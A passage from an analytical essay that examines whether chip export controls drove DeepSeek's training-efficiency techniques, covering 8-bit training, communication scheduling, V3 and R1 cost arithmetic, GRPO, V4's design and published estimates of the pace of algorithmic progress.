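Rounding caused two problems. The first is that an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so a single very large number can force the software to scale down all the numbers around it until the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an outlier affects only its own group. The second is that Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H800, keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products,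 DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 percent. V3's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in formats with more bits.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The models' prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training. American laboratories had the same incentive to use 8-bit training, and those using Hopper chips had to overcome the same hardware flaw.

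### Working around slow links

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires chips to exchange more data. V3 spreads the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so chips constantly have to send tokens to other chips and receive them back. If DeepSeek had done nothing about it, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

The eight chips within a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and the servers communicate with each other over InfiniBand, a slower network standard. Of the two, Nvidia slowed only NVLink for the Chinese market, to 400 gigabytes per second on the H800, counting both directions. In practice, NVLink carries about 160 gigabytes per second each way, compared with 50 over InfiniBand.

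DeepSeek's most direct response to the H800's reduced NVLink speed was to train V3 without tensor parallelism. This common method divides each large multiplication among several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided it in training because it is inefficient at that speed. Without it, each chip has to hold more of the model, so the engineers saved memory elsewhere, for example by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

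DeepSeek also limited V3 to sending each token to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers. If several of its experts are in the same server, the token crosses InfiniBand to that server once, and NVLink passes it on to the other chips there. Together, these measures halve the maximum traffic between servers.

Zhao and colleagues present the four-server limit as a design for the H800, but it reduces traffic on the InfiniBand links, which Nvidia did not slow down when it redesigned the chip. H100 servers with the same network cards would have the same bottleneck. Even NVLink, which Nvidia did slow down, had spare capacity for this traffic. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token instead of eight without increasing communication time.

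DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, keeps chips computing while the remaining traffic moves between them. In large training runs, different groups of chips hold successive layers of the model. Each batch of text passes forward through the layers to produce predictions, then backward to work out how the parameters should change. Chips often sit idle until a batch reaches them. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While the data for one is in transit, the chips work on the other.

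DualPipe requires the chips to store two copies of the parameters, and the communication software occupies 20 of the H800's 132 processing units. Hiding traffic is more worthwhile when links are slow, so the controls may well have encouraged DeepSeek to develop the method. But much of the traffic came from spreading experts across servers, and DeepSeek says that DualPipe also saves time when there is little traffic to hide. The 8-bit format reduced traffic too, by halving the amount of data V3 had to send to the experts.

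The controls may have mattered more for the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, write that the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints." This is direct testimony that regulation limited DeepSeek's compute, though the engineers do not specify which policies or how many chips the company would otherwise have installed.

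### The arithmetic of the final run

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. For V3 the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 11.5 times as many as V3. The rule leaves out some of attention's computation. A fuller count by Zhao and colleagues gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, which reduces the overall ratio to about ten.

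DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.79 million H800 GPU hours. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 GPU hours for Llama, about 11 times as many.

By the simple rule, dividing operations by chip-hours gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip for both V3 and Llama. The fuller count raises V3's figure to about 390 trillion and hardly changes Llama's. DeepSeek's chips therefore worked at most slightly faster than Meta's, and nearly all of the saving came from mixture of experts, which reduced the arithmetic per token.

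The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling allowed H800s to run a model with heavy traffic between chips at least as fast as H100s ran a simpler one. These techniques mostly recovered speed that the traffic would have taken away, and they did not reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek's apparent efficiency advantage is measured in operations, so its workarounds for slow links contribute almost nothing to it, even though the export controls could explain them better than any other part of its engineering.

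Llama is also a favorable comparison for DeepSeek, because any good mixture-of-experts model would look compute-efficient beside a large dense one, and V3 benefited from several more months of progress across the field.

The famous figure of $5.6 million is rounded from $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the same 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching V3 to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage of training took 5,000. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version and repeat work.

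The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it counts only chip hours. In the final stage of training, V3 learned from the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the cost table has no entry for training that model.

The excluded work probably used a substantial amount of compute. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek first tests each technique extensively on small models, then makes a few adjustments at large scale, and then combines everything in one full run. The larger of the two models in the 8-bit tests resembled V2, which takes about 155 billion operations per token. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit training requires two such runs, which together would have used about a twelfth as much compute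 as V3's final run.

V2 was also a test, on an even larger scale. DeepSeek chose mixture of experts and latent attention for V3 because both had already worked in V2, a complete model with its own training run. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent chips and repeat V3's training using methods already known to work.

### R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard method at the time, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second model to estimate an answer's likely score. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares several answers to the same question.

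*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward. For mathematics, the program checks the final result against the known solution. For code, it runs a set of tests. GRPO then calculates how far each answer's reward, r_i, lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

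Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. To keep training stable, GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy.

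DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to the base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added training on example answers before and between two rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same examination, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

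The published cost is only $294,000, based on 147,000 chip hours at $2 an hour. R1-Zero used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip hours. R1 took 41,000, and producing the example answers took 5,000.

That amount covers only the last step. Adding the cost of V3's base model brings the total to about $5.9 million. The smaller amount also leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100s. The company writes that their promising results gave it the confidence to try the method on the full-sized model.

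GRPO avoids using a second large model, which would take up memory and computing time on any chip, so the method is useful to every laboratory. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to write millions of long answers, so V3's small cache and fast text generation helped reduce the compute needed to train R1.

### What changed in V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation of models in 2026, in two sizes called V4-Pro and V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest savings on very long texts. Latent attention makes each entry in V3's cache small, but the cache still gains an entry for every token. With a million tokens, storing the entries takes a lot of memory and searching through them takes a lot of compute.

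V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, quickly scores the merged entries, and reads only the most relevant. The second merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and reads every merged entry. In V4-Pro, for a text of a million tokens, the first kind stores 250,000 merged entries and reads 1,024 of them, while the second stores and reads about 7,800. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full, because nearby words tend to matter most.

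DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2, a later version of V3, needed. The figures for V4-Flash are 10 and 7 percent. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for less of the work. V4's training began with passages of only about 4,000 tokens, so these percentages are a poor guide to the compute used to train it. The savings mainly reduce the compute needed for serving users and for reinforcement learning with long answers, which matters to every laboratory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on V4-Flash's successor, describes further compression of the cache.

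V4 also has new connections between layers. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. V4 carries four parallel versions of this signal and learns how to mix them. Earlier designs of this type often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, because repeated mixing could amplify the signal. V4 prevents this by requiring the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. The change makes the model more capable for its size but lengthens each training step in the pipeline by 6.7 percent.

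Muon, V4's new optimizer, is meant to speed up training. An optimizer is the procedure for changing the parameters after each batch of text. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. DeepSeek adapted Muon from other researchers' published work and reports that the model learns faster and more stably with it. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek applied Muon separately to each of the parallel comparisons in attention, a variant that the developers of two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also found useful. Neither Muon nor the new connections are related to slow links.

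For V4, DeepSeek dropped V3's four-server limit, and its communication software now divides the experts into small groups so that chips can compute with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. Whether this hides all the communication time depends on how many operations the chips perform per byte transferred. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the length of the vector that represents the token, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it, where d is the expert's width. The ratio is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4-Pro, where d is 3,072. Each gigabyte per second of link speed therefore supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

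Wider experts do more arithmetic for each byte they receive, so a designer can make up for slow links by changing the model's shape. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to balance computing and link speed rather than keep adding bandwidth. It tested the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong existing software, though these tests do not show which chips trained V4. The controls are most likely to have influenced this part of V4.

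The six-operations rule gives a rough idea of how much compute V4's pretraining took.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

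V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model still beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, though it did worse on some mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek credits better data as well as the new design, so the techniques described here explain only part of the improvement.

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of each operation, and it combined them with a larger training run to build a more capable model.

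## Whether the savings beat the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress

V3 took about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but this does not show how much scarcity contributed. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, even at laboratories with plenty of chips. Scarcity could explain at most the part of V3's saving that exceeds this ordinary progress. Measuring that part requires knowing the rate of ordinary progress, which published estimates put at anywhere from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year.

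### Two readings of V3's saving

The case that V3 was nothing unusual comes mainly from Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend the chip controls, but his argument is specific enough to check in part.

He writes that AI companies constantly find ways to get the same result for less money. Many cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a rare one by a factor of 10. He guesses that the cost of a given capability now falls about fourfold a year, including gains from better hardware.

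Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained nine to twelve months before he wrote. He estimates that ordinary progress had since made a model of the same quality three to four times cheaper to train. He also judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he counts as another factor of two, so V3 could have cost eight times less than Sonnet and still have been on trend. At DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's," so outsiders cannot tell whether V3 did better or worse than his trend.

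He also cites Sonnet, which came from a company the controls did not restrict. The model came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about a tenth as much. Prices are a loose guide to training costs, but American companies were clearly cutting costs quickly too.

An essay by Epoch AI on algorithmic progress and compute spending also calls V3 an example of a long-running trend of about threefold savings a year, citing V3's tenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take about 25 months, but Llama came out only five months before V3. Either V3 was far ahead of the trend or Llama was far behind it.

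The gap in chip hours between V3 and Llama also fits the view that scarcity led to the savings. Josephson cites it as a sign that better algorithms can bring real advances even on limited hardware. Brookings argued that engineers who are short of chips work harder on efficiency. If so, V3 should have needed less compute than other models of its time, and it needed far less than Llama.

Amodei replies that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations and that its engineers are very talented. He offers no more evidence for this than Brookings does for the opposite. Epoch AI makes a better objection in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Modern language models, the laws relating performance to compute, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. But these breakthroughs expanded what AI can do, and scarcity might still have helped with the narrower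 task of reducing the compute that known methods need.

### Estimates of the trend

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023, considering pretraining only. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of such estimates. The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

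Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered newer models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related this score to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

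The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. The whole range runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the paper finds the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that score, then fits a line through them to estimate how much the required compute falls each year. The median across the scores is 16-fold, and an average that gives some scores more weight is about 60-fold. The MIRI researcher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

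*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* reports that the compute needed to reach one score falls twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach another falls 30,000-fold. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each date, so underestimating a single model's compute can determine the whole trend line.

Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess that efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but it also gives a reason to doubt that figure. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data may account for much of the remainder.

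*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further. It attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year, to better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and one correction to how laboratories balanced model size against data. The essay, whose author has no experience training language models, calls Amodei's rate of fourfold a year implausible because seven years at that pace would produce a 16,000-fold gain.

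According to the essay, Amodei may be counting some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of time its chips are busy falls from 60 percent to 40 percent in the larger cluster. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. The company is now using its new chips as well as it used the old ones, so counting the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency would repeat progress already included in the growth of its compute. DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links were largely of this kind.

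### V3 against GPT-4

GPT-4 is a useful starting point because it came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and was the best model of its time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly a sixth as much.

At threefold a year, the expected saving after 21 months is 3^(21/12), or about 6.8-fold. If V3 was only as good as GPT-4, DeepSeek saved slightly less than the trend predicts.

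V3 was better than the original GPT-4, though, so the sixfold figure understates the saving. If V3 was as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the saving was nearly 17-fold. GPT-4o's capability score of 1.77 is 0.17 higher than GPT-4's, and with k = 0.168, that difference multiplies the sixfold saving by e^(0.17/0.168), or about 2.8.

The table compares both savings with those predicted by each rate. The last two columns show V3's saving divided by the predicted saving, so a number above 1 means that V3 saved more than predicted.

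| Yearly fall in compute | What the estimate covers | Predicted saving after 21 months | V3 if as good as GPT-4 | V3 if as good as GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Learning algorithms only | 1.6-fold | 3.8 | 11 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.8-fold | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 6-fold | Most capable models | 23-fold | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 128-fold | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 1,290-fold | 0.005 | 0.01 |

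V3 clearly beats only the slowest trend, and that comparison is unfair because the trend excludes gains from better data. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, V3 is between slightly behind the trend and 2.4 times ahead of it. If Amodei is right that V3 was worse than GPT-4o by a factor of two, the top of that range falls to 1.2. If progress is sixfold a year or more, V3 shows no extra saving that scarcity could explain.

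The middle rows are less certain than they look because both V3's adjusted saving and the trend depend on k. With the Llama 2 value of k, V3's saving is about 4.5-fold a year, slightly ahead of the fourfold trend. With the Llama 3.1 value, it is about sixfold, far behind a trend of twentyfold.

The result changes if the starting point is Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4, because V3 then beats every rate in the table. V3 came out five months after Llama and took 11.5 times less compute. Over five months, a threefold yearly trend would give a saving of 1.6-fold, and even a 60-fold trend would give only 5.5-fold.

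Llama is a poor starting point because it was not efficient for its date. It used nearly twice the compute of GPT-4, which was 16 months older. Even if Llama was as good as GPT-4o, it would have needed only about a third of the compute Meta used if efficiency had improved threefold a year from GPT-4.

Llama 3 70B, a smaller model that Meta released in April 2024, is a fairer comparison. It took about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given quality threefold each year, the eight months between the two releases would account for a saving of about twofold. V3 achieved that saving and also performed much better, so it beat the trend in this comparison. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, because Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's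 design innovations.

V3 was probably a little ahead of the threefold trend but not the faster ones. The newer estimates are also partly circular because they include DeepSeek's own models. In MIRI's data, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp reached the highest score with the least compute. If scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the trend already includes some of that effect. The threefold estimate avoids this problem because its data end in 2023, but it describes an earlier period and leaves out the later stages of training.

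DeepSeek's being on trend doesn't show that the shortage was harmless or had no effect. The trend reflects the work of laboratories with far more compute for experiments, and DeepSeek may have kept up with them through its own discoveries or by borrowing theirs.

### Catching up and leading

The fastest estimates are so high partly because they measure how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating what older methods would have achieved in training runs that nobody carried out.

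Catching up takes less compute partly because followers can borrow the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs. They also know that the goal can be reached, which the leader could not be sure of beforehand. Some followers tune their models to the benchmarks they have to match, which makes the saving look larger than it is.

The way researchers measure catch-up also tends to exaggerate it, because the first model to reach a score may have relied on sheer scale, while the later models on the line are the ones that used the least compute out of many. One critic of the MIRI estimate argued that it depended mainly on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. When the MIRI researcher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result.

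Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released only seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek's saving was therefore not unique. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, so comparing them can't separate the effect of scarcity from that of catching up.

V3 followed GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it seems right to judge it against a catch-up rate. The rate for GPT-4's level is more relevant than MIRI's averages. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. At that rate, the saving after 21 months would be 43-fold, well above even V3's adjusted 17-fold. But the way to reach GPT-4's level with the least compute is to train a small model, and DeepSeek was trying to get close to the best models of late 2024. V3's smaller saving is therefore weak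 evidence that DeepSeek was inefficient.

### What the same savings do for a laboratory with more compute

A method that lets DeepSeek match an old model with less compute also lets a company with more compute build a better one. In the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is compute, a better method raises b, so every laboratory that adopts it gains the same amount of capability regardless of its compute.

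Suppose one laboratory has ten times another's training compute and both use equally good methods. With k = 0.168, the one with more compute leads by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. Frontier models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the lead equals roughly eight months of progress. If both laboratories then adopt a method that cuts compute needs sixfold, each gains 0.30 points and the lead stays the same.

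Epoch AI's essay on compute spending calls the two results the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability. The performance effect makes the largest training runs more rewarding because they produce better models than before. According to the essay, latent attention, shared experts and V3's method of balancing work among experts should keep helping in runs larger than any yet attempted. Methods that save a larger share of compute in larger runs would even widen the lead of a compute-rich laboratory.

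Companies have responded to past savings by spending more. According to the same essay, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Amodei expects American companies to adopt any DeepSeek methods they had not already found and use them to train better models in runs costing billions of dollars. DeepSeek can gain on its competitors only with methods they lack, and it publishes many of its own.

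## Whether efficiency innovations can be found with few experiments

A laboratory short of chips can keep making discoveries at close to its old pace if a few small tests are enough to find methods that competitors lack. Hiring more researchers won't help much, however, if the best methods show their advantage only in large runs.

### What published innovations cost

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives the most direct estimate of the compute behind such discoveries. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier models. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, published in 2017, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on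 one machine with eight chips, while V3's final training run took about 80,000 times as many operations.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers only had to check the speed. Some still needed a lot of hardware, because a method for spreading a model over hundreds of chips has to be tested at that scale. The most demanding one used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

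Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. About half used less than the training compute of GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. His list gives these counts for other caps:

| Cap on operations per innovation | Innovations below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 |
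| 10^24 | 36 of 36 |

Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of work. The compute totals support this conclusion. All the published experiments behind the 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in total, less than half as many as V3's final run. V3's cluster could have completed them all in about 25 days at the speed it reached in that run.

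But counting innovations gives a minor trick the same weight as a new architecture. The seven that took more than 10^23 operations account for nearly 80 percent of the compute. They include DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, latent attention, multi-token prediction and a method for 8-bit training. A cap of 10^23 operations would have allowed four-fifths of the innovations on the list but ruled out much of what made V3 cheap to train and run.

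The count also covers only experiments that researchers chose to publish. It leaves out failed ideas, early exploration and most later checks at larger scale, so Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute used. The compute needed could still be lower than these totals, because researchers with fewer chips could have used less compute on their tests. As estimates of the compute needed, the totals could therefore be too low or too high, and the list doesn't show which.

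Finding new innovations is also getting more expensive. Excluding those that took almost no training, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Researchers may be running out of ideas that they can test with little compute, in which case a chip shortage will do more harm every year. Or they may use more compute because they have more, which would fit Barnett's finding that innovations developed on more hardware also used more operations.

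### Testing techniques at two sizes

A count of past spending can't show whether smaller tests would have worked. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by sorting techniques into two classes. Compute-independent techniques save about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Compute-dependent techniques, which other researchers call scale-dependent innovations, help little or even do harm in small runs but improve efficiency in large ones.

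The study measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same performance. Drawing on earlier papers, it estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques had gains of less than 2. The figure of 11 for mixture of experts is the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's chip hours to DeepSeek-V3's, so it includes the effect of every other difference between the two models.

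For their own experiments, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one technique at a time and compared how quickly the models' prediction error fell. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (a smaller key-value cache) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
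| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (less traffic to and from memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization (steadier signals between layers) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Josephson, one of the researchers, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that DeepSeek's most effective techniques were compute-dependent, and that such techniques account for perhaps 99 percent of historical gains. On this view, chip controls make it harder to discover the kind of breakthrough V3 relied on.

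The experiments don't support that conclusion, since they included neither mixture of experts nor latent attention. One critic also pointed out that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, but the researchers judged it by how well the model learned. A poor result on that measure doesn't mean a small test would have missed the benefit.

A small test did reveal the benefit of multi-query attention. Sanderson and colleagues themselves note that the 2019 paper introducing it reported a drop in the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. An engineer can calculate the size of the cache on paper, so nobody needed a large model to predict that the benefit would grow. Experiments were needed only to check that the model still wrote good text.

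The critic was responding to an earlier version of the study, which tested only one compute-dependent technique, multi-query attention. The revised version adds sparse attention, but the same objection applies. The researchers classed sparse attention as compute-dependent because it is mainly useful for very long texts, and they again measured only prediction error.

The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both of these techniques ended with a lower error than the baseline (3.42 for sparse attention, against 3.54). They must therefore have reached the baseline's error within the allotted training steps, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1, yet the published gain for sparse attention is 0.96. If the error figures are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would be better evidence of compute dependence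 than the published gain. But two models that differ only about twofold in size are weak evidence for any trend. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger, so those techniques depended on scale too, in the opposite direction.

The critic argues more broadly that researchers can discover a technique at small scale even if it works much better at large scale, as long as its benefit grows predictably. He estimates that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10^19 operations each. Barnett's figure for the transformer is four times that, which is still very small. However, DeepSeek's later versions of mixture of experts and attention took more than 10^23 operations, and the critic grants that recent techniques may be harder to judge from small runs.

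Josephson answers a similar argument by pointing out that leading laboratories now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal compute-dependent effects. Hundreds of H100s are out of reach for most university groups, but not for DeepSeek, which trained V3 on more than 2,000 comparable chips.

Because of this objection, the experiments cannot be used as evidence about DeepSeek. The objection does not settle whether the most valuable techniques depend on scale, but there is better evidence on that question.

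### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at many sizes. They described each design's prediction error, L, as a function of training compute, C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the error that no model can eliminate, A is a constant for each design, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the error. The fitted α is 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

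Most later improvements did not behave this way. When the researchers replaced four components of the modern transformer with their older equivalents, α barely changed, at 0.089. The improvements also overlapped. In a small model, the separate gains from everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual measure for gains that multiply. In small training runs, all the innovations combined yield a gain of less than 100-fold.

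The older estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* was about 20,000-fold, with only a fifth of the progress coming from the transformer. It treated the transformer's gain as fixed at about sevenfold. If the gain instead grows with compute, some of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was the transformer yielding larger gains as companies bought more chips.

The second innovation shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla team showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models. By Barnett's count, the correction took about 10^23 operations. But the later researchers also blamed Kaplan's way of counting parameters and a fixed setting at the start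 of training. More careful work might have caught those errors without more chips, which is one way labor could plausibly substitute for compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations. They used other papers' estimates of the gain from mixture of experts, left better data and tokenizers out of the 3,360-fold total because the estimates were too uncertain, and did not study reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns against relying too heavily on one paper that extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

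The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two values of α. If that difference were a quarter larger or smaller, the total would range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, even with the fitted curves held in place at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the progress across that range. However, a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap, and because so few innovations were tested, the many untested ones may together contribute a lot.

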